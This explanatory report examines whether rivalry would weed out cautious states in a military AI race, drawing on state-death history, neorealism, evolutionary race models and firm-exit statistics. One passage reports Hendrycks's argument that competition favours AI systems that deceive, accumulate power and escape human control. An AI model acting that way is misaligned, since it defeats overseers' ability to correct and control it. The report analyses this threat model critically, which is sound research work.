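# State Death Since 1945 and Whether Competition Weeds Out Cautious States in an AI Race

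## The claim that competition removes cautious states

State death is the formal loss of a state's control over its own foreign policy, through conquest, long occupation, merger or break-up. South Vietnam died in 1975, when the North conquered it, and East Germany died in 1990, when it merged into the Federal Republic. Few states have died since the Second World War, and fewer still by force. State death matters outside the history of borders because an influential theory of international politics treats states rather like firms in a market, where those that compete well survive and the others fail.

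That theory is now also used in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Armed forces want AI to find targets, steer drones and plan operations, but these systems can fail in unforeseen ways. A government can guard against such failures by testing for longer, building in safeguards and leaving certain decisions to a person. In this report, a cautious state is one that accepts the delay and cost of these measures, and a reckless state is one that skips them to gain speed. Safety-cutting means dropping tests, safeguards or human checks to develop or field a system sooner. The worry is that cautious states will lose out in a race between rivals until only reckless ones remain.

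### The argument and the objection

Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety work costs speed.
2. States that develop or field military AI more slowly do worse against their rivals.
3. States that do worse disappear, shrink or change course.
4. This happens fast enough to matter while the race is still on.
5. So states end up cutting safety, whatever their leaders want.

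Premise 1 is true of most testing in the short run, though a fault that a test would have caught can later cause a longer delay than the test. Premise 2 holds only if the faster system works. An army gains little from fielding a drone a year early if the drone then attacks its own side. Even if both premises hold, premise 3 raises a problem specific to states because it groups together three different outcomes. If a state disappears, its caution disappears too. A state that shrinks may stay as cautious as before but have less influence. A state that changes course survives but is no longer cautious. The words "whatever their leaders want" in the conclusion are easiest to defend if disappearance is common, since the preferences of a state that no longer exists don't affect anything. Premise 4 adds a time limit. If the decisive period of an AI race lasts ten or twenty years, a process that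 takes a century to reduce the number of cautious states is too slow to enforce anything.

The objection to this claim is that states rarely disappear. Firms often close, fail or sell themselves to rivals, so it is easy to believe that a market punishes a firm for carrying costs that its competitors avoid. But in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) observes that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive, and that few states have been destroyed since 1945. Rendall therefore asks, "How stringent can selection be?" If almost no state dies, whatever its policy, then death is unlikely to be what forces every state to adopt the same policy.

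### What selection needs

"Selection" here means a change in how common a trait is, caused by those with the trait surviving, growing or being copied at different rates from those without it. This definition is not limited to living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three general conditions for selection: individuals must vary, later versions of an individual must tend to resemble earlier ones (which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must spread at different rates.

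Variation in safety is the easiest of these conditions for states to meet. Governments differ in how much testing they demand, and selection could begin from quite small differences.

Retention is harder, because a state has to stay cautious long enough for its caution to affect whether it survives. Suppose a government insists on two years of trials for every autonomous weapon, its successor scraps the rule, and the country loses a war a decade later. The defeat has removed a state that was no longer cautious. Selection among states can do very little to weed out a policy that changes with each election or defence minister, even if the penalty for holding it is severe.

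The condition that people most often take for granted is that cautious states must do worse because of their caution. If an invader picks a victim for its oil or ports, and the victim happens to have strict rules for military software, cautious states become slightly rarer for a reason unrelated to those rules. This is drift, which is change that comes from chance and not from the trait's effect on success. Rendall illustrates the point with two gazelles, one fast and one slow. If a predator happens to catch the fast one, that doesn't show that slowness was the fitter trait. Such accidents average out over thousands of gazelles but may not over a handful of state deaths, so even a run of cautious victims would be weak evidence that caution caused their deaths.

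### Reckless about safety, reckless towards neighbours

International relations scholars use the word "reckless" differently from the AI argument. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist behind neorealism, assumed that states often behave recklessly. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer (2009) argues that this assumption implies a more competitive world than Waltz described. Rendall's reckless states are risk-taking aggressors: Napoleonic France, Hitler's Germany and Putin's Russia. In both works recklessness concerns how a state treats other states, while in the AI argument it concerns how a state treats its own tests and safeguards.

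Aggression and a willingness to deploy untested technology are different traits, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other. A government might attack its neighbour with weapons that its engineers have tested for years. Another government, with no plans to attack anyone, might rush an untried missile-defence system into service out of fear. Neorealists point out that coalitions have repeatedly formed against would-be conquerors and beaten them. This does not show that states fail when they deploy untested technology, because those coalitions formed in response to invasions. It is hard to imagine one forming because a state had run too few software trials, which outsiders may not even be able to see. Nor do the successes of aggressors show that deploying untested technology works. Bismarck's wars made Prussia the core of a dominant power, but they are not evidence about whether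 a state gains by fielding a half-tested weapon.

"Cautious" also has two meanings, because a state can be cautious about war and still rush its research. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, describes the United States and the Soviet Union as having become wary and forbearing towards each other in every crucial case, because with only two great powers each could see exactly where the danger lay. This was caution about war, but it does show that intense rivalry need not make rivals careless about everything.

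### Who makes the argument for AI

The fullest evolutionary version of the claim comes from a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and it is mainly about AI systems. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces determines which designs spread and which vanish, and expects the winners to be systems that deceive, gather power and escape human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and draws heavily on that paper. Mathematical models of AI races, in which players copy whatever strategy earns more, give a related result for players who pay for safety.

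Hendrycks discusses states mainly in a scenario that he labels speculative. In it, people hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and quicker, and the companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted" while the others expand their influence. Hendrycks treats companies and countries alike here and does not specify what it would mean for a country to be outcompeted.

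Hendrycks offers a history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that a person could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was far harder to follow. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, systems performed better but became less transparent. This description is fair, but it shows researchers adopting methods that worked better, and it does not establish whether they did so because of rivalry or because the methods were useful. Deep learning also spread without any country having to fall.

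Of Hendrycks's arguments, the one about speed applies least well to states. Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the number of years, and that many generations of AI systems could pass in minutes. States have no comparable turnover, and the same few dozen governments that matter at the start of an AI race will, barring a catastrophe, still be there at the end. Selection could therefore be strong among AI systems but almost absent among the states that use them.

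One of Hendrycks's own examples shows that a company can outlast a failed product by copying a competitor. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Microsoft stayed in business and moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has defended a broader thesis since writing a dissertation on technological determinism in the early 2010s. Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Many sociologists of technology reject such views because, when they look closely at how people developed a bicycle or an aeroplane, they find people making choices and often reaching dead ends. Dafoe answers that competition narrows the choices over the long run,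 a position called military–economic adaptationism. On this view, once one group uses a technology to real advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Competition is therefore strong only if somebody takes up the technology, it confers a real advantage, and the pressure reaches those who hold out. An ocean, a strong ally or a nuclear arsenal can each delay that pressure. The word "eventually" also gives no date. Dafoe wants to explain very large patterns, such as the growth in the energy that civilisations use or in the speed of transport, and a tendency that is reliable over centuries may leave a government free to resist it for a decade. In the same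 interview, Dafoe remarks that in pivotal moments a great deal has depended on the ideas and character of the few people in the room. That seems to conflict with the claim that states will cut safety whatever their leaders want, unless the two statements apply to different spans of time, which is probably what Dafoe intends.

Adopting a technology is also different from cutting corners on its safety. Dafoe's mechanism, if it works, explains why no great power could stay out of military AI for long. Extending it to explain why states would cut corners requires premise 1 and the further assumption that the time a state saves by skipping tests is itself a decisive advantage.

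Japan is a good test of what "forced" means. For about two centuries, its rulers had kept out most foreign contact and much foreign technology. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought American steam warships into the bay below the capital, and the United States then forced Japan to open to trade. Within fifteen years the Meiji Restoration had overthrown the old government, and a frantic effort to catch up began. Military competition quickly ended the policy of holding back, against the wishes of those who had upheld it, but Japan survived as a state.

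### From firms to states

The comparison between states and firms entered the study of world politics mainly through Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned that states must look after their security or risk decline and destruction, just as firms must make profits or risk bankruptcy. Rendall traces the idea to economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who had argued that profitable firms survive in a market whether or not anyone in them calculates well.

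Waltz gave two mechanisms by which successful policies come to prevail. Competition weeds out the states that do badly, and socialization leads the survivors to imitate whoever is doing well. The theory was attractive because it did not require wise leaders. Firms may "blunder along", in Waltz's phrase, and the market will select those that happen to act sensibly. The most forceful part of the AI argument comes from this idea. It holds that if the environment selects which policies prevail, then what a president or a general thinks about safety makes no difference in the end.

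Waltz claimed much less in his later writing. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996), he compares international politics to an oligopoly, a market with only a few large firms, rather than to perfect competition. Under perfect competition, the market eliminates any firm that fails to behave as its situation requires, and an observer can predict behaviour exactly. In an oligopoly, each firm has room to manoeuvre, and a theorist can say "nothing for sure" about what it will do. Waltz also argues that outside pressure explains what a state does only when it outweighs the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens". Anyone who cites him to show that rivalry will dictate a government's rules for testing AI is relying on perfect competition, which he did not consider the right comparison.

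Waltz also conceded that states die much less often than firms. Critics raised this early, and economists had already made an equivalent objection about firms. Rendall quotes Edith Penrose, who wrote in 1952 that nothing about the way new firms arise ensures that there will be more of them than can survive, so one cannot assume competition harsh enough to leave only the best adapted. The objection is stronger for states, because new ones have appeared much faster than old ones have died, and there is no large group of challengers ready to replace a state that fails. Garlick (2025), in *Evolution in International Relations*, adds that Waltz interpreted natural selection loosely and had no rigorous grasp of the science. That alone would not refute the theory, since Waltz offered only an analogy. But the analogy's conclusion holds only where its conditions do, including a substantial death rate.

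Robert Keohane, who edited the 1986 volume that collected the main criticisms of Waltz, argues in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics* that maxims about world politics that hold only under certain conditions become dangerous guides outside them. Keohane's example is the rule that concessions breed aggression. Western governments took this rule from their experience with Hitler, but it was not necessarily right for Britain and France in dealing with Egypt in the 1950s. "Competition removes the unfit" is a similar maxim, and it may describe restaurants on a street much better than it describes a system of some two hundred states.

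Waltz replied that great powers rise and fall in rank even if they do not die. The low death rate is also not evidence against socialization, because only surviving states can imitate others.

### Elimination or choice

So safety-cutting could spread among states in two ways. Cautious states could die and leave the reckless behind, or cautious states could survive and their governments could decide to stop being cautious. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of how a trait's frequency changes, keeps the two apart:

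Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for a cautious state and 0 for a reckless one, so the average, z̄, is the share of states that are cautious. Let w be 1 if a state survives the period and 0 if it dies, so the average, w̄, is the share that survive. The first term on the right is the change from cautious and reckless states surviving at different rates. The second is the change from surviving states altering their policy (Δz).

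Suppose that half of 100 states are cautious, and that over ten years two cautious states die and no reckless state does. The cautious share falls from 50 per cent to 48 out of 98, or about 49 per cent. If ten of the surviving cautious governments also drop their safety work, the share falls to 38 out of 98, or about 39 per cent. Deaths account for about one percentage point of the fall and policy changes for about ten, even though two violent deaths in a decade, both of cautious states, would be very unusual for the period since 1945.

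A government can come under pressure to cut safety even if no state dies. It may have lost influence or fear losing it, have watched a rival succeed with a faster programme, or have come to office because voters or officers blamed its predecessor for falling behind. Together, these pressures may be strong. Unlike elimination, though, they change policy only if someone decides to change it, and that decision depends on what that person believes about the rivals and the weapon. An inspection, a treaty or a bad accident can change those beliefs early enough to affect the decision.

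## What evolutionary race models mean by selection

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that tracks how common each strategy becomes in a population when higher-earning strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model behind much of its application to AI races, and several later papers extend that model. In it, unsafe behaviour can take over a whole population even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. The behaviour spreads only because players copy one another, and no player ever disappears.

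### The race

Two development teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to be the first to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures or ignores them. Following them reduces its payoff by c, and a safe team moves at speed 1, so it needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe team avoids that loss and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. The teams also share a small benefit, b, in each round from their existing products, and the faster team gets more of it. The team that finishes first wins a much larger prize, B. If both finish together, they split it.

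Ignoring safety brings two risks. A team that always ignores safety has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and a team that ignores it half the time runs half that risk. Outsiders may also discover that a team is ignoring safety, and the team then earns no product income for that round. In the basic version of the model, a setback hurts only the team that caused it.

In Han and colleagues' model, a player can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. The conditional strategy achieves little in a short race, although similar strategies are well known for sustaining cooperation in other repeated games by punishing cheats. The conditional player is safe in the first round, so an unsafe rival pulls ahead. From then on both move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its lead and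 takes the whole prize.

A race is "short" here when the prize, divided by the number of rounds it takes to win, is far larger than the benefit from any single round. In the main short-race runs, B is 10,000 and W is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while b is 4.

### Why unsafe play spreads when safe play pays more

Suppose that ignoring safety makes a team one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5) and that an unsafe team has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything (p_r = 0.6). With B/W = 100, the per-round terms are small enough to leave out. Two safe teams finish together and each earn 50 per round. A safe team that races an unsafe one loses the prize and earns nothing. The unsafe team wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round, but has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so it averages 60. Two unsafe teams split the 150, and with the same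 40 per cent chance of keeping their winnings, each averages 30.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe team earns | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team earns | 60 | 30 |

Teams earn 50 each if all of them are safe and 30 each if all of them are unsafe. But a team earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

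The general condition for safety to be better for the group comes from comparing the two cases in which both teams behave alike. Two safe teams each earn half of B/W. Two unsafe teams each earn half of s × B/W, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − p_r. The safe pair earns more when

p_r > 1 − 1/s

which is one third when s is 1.5.

Whether safety spreads is a different question. Han and colleagues answer it by asking which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning which earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a large population, a newcomer with the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to convert everyone else than a newcomer with the other strategy would be. In the example, safe play earns 50 + 0 across the two kinds of rival and unsafe play earns 60 + 30, so unsafe play is favoured. In general, a safe team wins half a prize from a safe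 rival and nothing from an unsafe one, while an unsafe team wins a whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, which is three times as much before speed and setbacks come in. That is where the 3 comes from in the condition for safety to be favoured:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, this threshold is about 0.78. If the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, the group would do better if everyone acted safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 0.33, the gain in speed is worth the risk even for the group. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that safe behaviour prevails without regulation.

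These results depend heavily on the race being short. When Han and colleagues extend it to a million rounds, the prize is too remote to matter much, and teams depend on their income from each round. Safe strategies then do best unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of being found out are low. Under some conditions, the group would even earn more by taking more risks than the copying process leads it to take. The model therefore shows that players who choose safety lose when a very large prize is close and the danger is moderate, not that they lose races in general.

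### Copying does the work of selection

The payoffs have no effect until players respond to them. In this model, a player compares its own payoff with someone else's and copies the other player's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the other player's payoff minus its own. The number β is the selection intensity, which measures how strongly a difference in payoff affects what players copy. If β is 0, the probability is always one half, whatever anyone earns, and strategies become more or less common by drift alone. If β is very large, players nearly always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

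When a safe team that has earned 0 compares itself with an unsafe rival that has earned 60, it switches to the rival's strategy with probability 0.998 at β = 0.1, the value in the main runs. At β = 0.001, the lowest value that Han and colleagues try, that probability falls to 0.515. The unsafe team would then copy the safe one with probability 0.485, so copying the lower earner is almost as likely as copying the higher one.

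In a population of 100, each team's payoff is its average against all the others, so the gap is usually smaller than 60. One unsafe team among 99 safe ones averages 60, while the safe teams average 49.5 because they mostly race each other. At β = 0.1, a safe team that compares itself with the unsafe one switches with probability 0.74. This probability rises as safe teams become rarer, reaching 0.95 for the last one, which earns nothing while the unsafe teams average about 30.

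Even a slight bias in copying can have a large effect over time. With only the two unconditional strategies and the payoffs in the table, a single unsafe team eventually converts a population of 100 safe teams with probability 0.65 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.01 if copying were purely random. At β = 0.001, where each act of copying is nearly random, the probability is only 0.02, but a single safe team is over seven times less likely to convert an unsafe population. Over the very long run, the population therefore spends about 88 per cent of its time unsafe.

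The model's charts show percentages like this one. Han and colleagues assume that teams try another strategy at random, but so rarely that each one has always died out or spread to every team before the next is tried. Nearly all the time, therefore, every team plays the same strategy, and the "frequency" of unsafe play is the share of time when they all play unsafe.

### The same equations with and without deaths

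The population in this model has a fixed size, and every team survives to the end. The survival term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and unsafe behaviour spreads only because teams change what they do.

In their supplement, Han and colleagues write that "natural selection/social learning" would push the population towards ignoring safety, as though the two were interchangeable. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han 2023) summarises the same results using "natural selection" alone, and describes a population of 100 development teams that includes both AI companies and nations. Someone who has read Waltz on states and bankrupt firms could easily misread this as meaning that the careful nations perish.

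Stafford and Trager (2022) read it in a similar way. In *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology-sharing deals between rival states, they object that the evolutionary approach assumes natural selection "can weed out unsafe AI developers". Their objection concerns the removal of unsafe players, while the argument about states concerns the removal of cautious ones. In both cases, the description is wrong if "developers" means the teams themselves, because selection in the model removes a strategy, and the teams that used it carry on with another.

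The confusion has a mathematical cause. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), which applies the same kind of copying rule to a different problem, describes β as the strength of imitation but calls the process a "birth-death process". Both descriptions fit because the equations track only how many players use each strategy. That number changes by one whether a player adopts another's strategy or dies and is replaced by the other player's offspring.

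The version with deaths is a natural fit for bacteria in a dish. Applied to states, it requires a cautious state to die and a new state to take its place and adopt the safety policy of a reckless one. Annexation by a conqueror would not count, because it would leave one state fewer and the model's population has a fixed size. For recklessness to spread from one state to all of a hundred, at least 99 such replacements would have to take place, and the historical rate of state death determines how many years that would take. If states copy each other instead, the same change requires 99 governments to change their policies, which could in principle happen within a year.

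In evolutionary game theory, "weak selection" means that β is small, so differences in payoff have little effect on which strategies players choose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race and found that a model with weak selection (β = 0.01) fitted their choices better than one with β = 2. Differences in payoff therefore explain little of what the participants did, and their choices were noisy. This result has nothing to do with participants being eliminated, whereas a political scientist who says that selection among states is weak usually means that few states die.

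The rate of state death and the strength of selection, β, can vary independently. If selection works through state death, β would be large even when states died very rarely, as long as the victims were almost always cautious. Policy would largely determine who died, although the process would be slow. If states died often but at random, β would be zero. A value of β from a laboratory game cannot be applied to world politics, because its meaning depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

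Rendall's objection does not apply to this model, because the model does not depend on any state dying. For the same reason, the model does not support the claim that cautious states will be eliminated.

### From a hundred teams to a few great powers

If the model is about imitation, it could still apply to states, provided they imitate in roughly the way its players do. One of several reasons for doubt is that perhaps five states, or only two, matter most in a race for advanced military AI, and chance has more influence in a small group. With the payoffs in the table and β = 0.001, a population of 100 is unsafe 88 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 53 per cent for a population of five. At β = 0.1, both are almost always unsafe.

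A small population also makes it harder for safety to be favoured at all. The threshold of 1 − 1/(3s) is an approximation for large populations. For a population of Z players, the same equations give

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/((3Z − 2)s)

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for 100 players, 0.85 for five and 1 for two, so with only two players, copying favours unsafe play at any risk short of certain disaster. Players copy whoever is ahead of them, and when one of two rivals is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one is always ahead on average. In a large population, players can also see safe teams prosper when they race each other, an example that two superpowers don't have.

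Two superpowers also have good reason not to behave like this. If the risk of a setback is 90 per cent, an unsafe team facing a safe rival averages 15, but it would earn 50 by staying safe. A government that worked this out would stay safe. It would cut safety only if it cared more about beating its rival than about its own results, or if it expected the rival to be unsafe. Governments sometimes do think like that, but this is an assumption about their motives that doesn't follow from competition.

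Another difficulty is that the players learn by completing a race, comparing earnings and racing again, and every pair of teams competes for its own prize. If states are racing towards a single decisive technology, the losers will discover what worked too late to use it. The model better fits a series of smaller contests, over drones, then missile warning, then cyber-defence, in which a state that lost one could change its methods before the next. But each contest would have a smaller prize, and the bleak result for short races depends on a prize far larger than everything else.

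The players also know more than a government could. The 60 that an unsafe team earns against a safe one is the average of earning 150 four times out of ten, when all goes well, and 0 the other six. A state watching a single rival sees only one of these outcomes. If a safe team that earned 0 compared itself with what actually happened to its unsafe rival, then at β = 0.1 it would switch with probability 0.70 instead of 0.998, because six times out of ten the rival would have earned 0 too. One visible disaster early in a race could matter far more to real governments than to players who respond only to averages.

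Finally, the model does not specify how much calendar time its long run takes. A step is one occasion on which a player might copy another, and the equations do not specify whether such occasions come every month or every thirty years. The W rounds measure the length of a race, not the time between changes of strategy. A result that unsafe play prevails 88 per cent of the time in the long run therefore does not show that it would prevail before an AI race was over.

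### What later versions changed

Some extensions make the outlook for safety worse. Han and colleagues' supplement extends the model to races among N teams. The threshold above which safety is favoured becomes 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.78 for two teams and 0.94 for five. It rises because a race with more teams is more likely to include at least one unsafe team that takes the prize from all the careful ones.

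The supplement also covers setbacks that hurt safe rivals as well as the unsafe team. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because the safe team has already lost the prize to its unsafe rival and a shared setback can take away only its small income from each round. The model is seriously limited for military AI because it has no payoff bad enough to represent a malfunction that starts a war, which could harm a bystander far more than losing its earnings from the race.

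Other extensions of the basic model, in which every team meets every other on equal terms, are more encouraging. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the teams on networks instead. A regular grid, in which each team competes with four neighbours, changes the results very little. But when a few teams have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole population through a well-connected minority. World politics as a whole looks more like the uneven network than the grid, but the few great powers in an AI race all compete with one another, which is closer to the basic model.

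In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe team can also slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so slows the safe team somewhat too. If the punishment brings both teams to a halt, selection favours safety throughout the dilemma zone. Where the risk is low, however, punishment can suppress innovation that would have benefited everyone, a problem that rewarding safe teams avoids. Han's 2023 summary describes a voluntary safety agreement under which only teams that sign and then break it face sanctions. More recently, researchers have tested how people play a version of the race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests how language models play it.

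### Unsafe races without selection

A race can lead players to cut safety even if nobody dies and nobody copies anyone. In the worked example's prisoner's dilemma, a player who understood the payoffs would choose to be unsafe without waiting to see how others fared. In rational-choice models of AI races, each player likewise knows the rules, predicts what its rivals will do and picks its best response.

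Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that compete to build a powerful military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology will work without a disaster if that state wins. Safety reduces a state's performance in the race one for one. The probability that a state wins is

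1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. This is the same mathematical function as the copying rule, with m where β was. In Han and colleagues' model, it gives the probability that a player changes its policy after seeing the results. Here it gives the probability of winning, and both states have set their policies before the race is decided.

A disaster is worth 0 to both states, and winning safely is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much it minds losing to that rival. For two states that know they are equally capable, each one's best response is a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that is more than 1. If m is 4 and η is 1, both states choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 each. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had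 the same chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. They end up worse off because each could improve its chance of winning by being slightly less safe than the other.

Enmity also drives the results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state far behind has little to gain from taking the risk, but one that is close behind and dreads its rival's victory will cut corners for a chance to overtake it. Making the technology safer can raise the total risk, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions.

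The model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, comes closest to reproducing the effect that people attribute to selection. Any number of players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, and the chance of a catastrophe for everyone depends only on the loosest restrictions chosen. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk of catastrophe. So in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its choice alone, all of them choose the same level, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. How much restraint they can sustain depends on the player who is most eager to win, so the cautious players survive but their caution has no effect on policy.

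Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually the most dangerous number and that adding more reduces recklessness. Han and colleagues found the opposite. The results differ because the models treat small advantages differently. In Han and colleagues' model, one unsafe team takes the entire prize from any number of safe ones, so each extra team makes that outcome more likely. In Polborn's, a player who loosens restrictions slightly gains a slight edge, which is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals. Neither result is a reliable guide to whether a third great power would make a real AI race more or less dangerous.

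The same logic applies to companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. This result does not depend on firms going bankrupt, although they do in real markets.

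Leaders' wishes still affect the outcome more in these models than they would if competition eliminated cautious states. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player's attitude matters a great deal, and changing it would change everyone's behaviour. In the example from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, halving η from 1 to 0.5 raises both states' safety from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk of disaster, while the technology and the balance of capability stay the same.

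## How often firms exit, and whether exit punishes safety

In the United States, about half of new businesses close within five years. Of the private businesses that opened in March 2013, 79.6 per cent were still operating after one year, 50.6 per cent after five and 34.7 per cent after ten, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025) gives a similar five-year survival rate, 51.6 per cent, for businesses that opened in March 2019, despite the pandemic. State rates ranged from 41.1 per cent in Washington to 57.6 per cent in West Virginia.

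A hazard rate is the chance that a business open at the start of a year closes before the year ends. Of the businesses that opened in 2013, 37.6 per cent were still open after nine years and 34.7 per cent after ten, so the hazard rate in the tenth year was 1 − 34.7/37.6, or 7.7 per cent. The average over the decade was 1 − 0.347^(1/10), or 10 per cent a year.

| Group | Share lost per year |
| --- | --- |
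| US businesses opened in 2013, first year | 20.4% |
| The same businesses, fifth year | 8.5% |
| The same businesses, tenth year | 7.7% |
| US businesses opened in 1994, twenty-third year | 4.1% |
| All US businesses, year to March 2025 | about 13% |
| Listed North American companies, all exits | about 6% |
| Listed North American companies, bankruptcy or liquidation only | about 0.5% |

The figure for the oldest group comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018). The figure for all businesses comes from the quarterly counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). In the year to March 2025, about 1.2 million businesses closed for good and about 1.3 million opened.

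The "businesses" in these statistics are establishments, usually single locations. When a chain closes one of its shops, the Bureau records a death even though the firm survives. The Bureau also tries to link a business's records across a change of owner, so a shop that stays open under a new owner does not count as a death. The figures therefore measure how often workplaces close, which is only a rough guide to how often firms exit.

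### Closure and takeover

Large companies usually exit through takeovers. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as dead once it stopped reporting sales, whatever the reason. Their main estimates put the half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to disappear, at 10 to 12 years, a hazard rate of about 6 per cent a year. Leaving out companies still alive in 2009 would have cut the estimated half-life to about seven years, because it would have excluded many of the longest-lived companies.

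Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of these deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as failures, a listed company's chance of failing in a given year was about 0.5 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because another 43 per cent of the deaths were classed as "other" or "unlisted", and some of those companies must have been in trouble. Even if all of them had failed, the rate would be only about 3 per cent.

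A takeover ends a company's separate existence, but it is weak evidence that the company was doing badly. A firm may sell itself because it is running out of money or because a rival will pay a high price for its products. The effect on safety depends on whose practices the merged company keeps. If a reckless firm buys a careful one and adopts its testing procedures, caution spreads even though the careful firm has exited.

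Outright closure mostly affects small firms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, closing firms shed 911,000 jobs in the last quarter of 2025, 874,000 of them at firms with fewer than 50 employees. Only 5,000 were at firms with 250 or more, which rounds to 0.0 per cent of employment at firms of that size. Old businesses also employ a disproportionate share of workers. Grimoldby (2026), in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, reports that American establishments dating from before March 1993 are 14 per cent of the total but employ 38 per cent of the workers. The high death rate people have in mind when they compare states with firms is therefore mainly that of young restaurants and building contractors. A great power is more like a large, old company, and those seldom close.

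### Selection without anyone maximising

Economics textbooks described firms as maximising profit, but managers plainly lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed replacing that assumption with selection by exit. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, so the idea was connected with defence planning long before Waltz applied it to states.

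Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, even though no traveller planned a route or changed it. Moving the petrol to another road changes the traffic pattern, again without any new decision by the travellers. In terms of the Price equation, all of this change comes from the survival term.

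Stephen Enke made the same point in 1951 with houseflies. In the passage Rendall quotes, Enke says that nobody credits the flies inside a warm house on a cold night with great powers of analysis, since equally clever flies are dying outside. He added that where competition is intense, only firms that come close to the best available policy will survive in the long run. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. If firms that fall far short of maximum profit go out of business, economists can treat the remaining ones as if they maximised it.

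Alchian's version is weaker than Friedman's. In his account, a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made a larger one. Its success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, so somebody wins the race "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm that spends 2 per cent of its revenue on avoidable safety work can therefore survive indefinitely if it has a better product, or if its rivals waste 3 per cent on something else. Competition removes it only if the cost of safety pushes it into loss.

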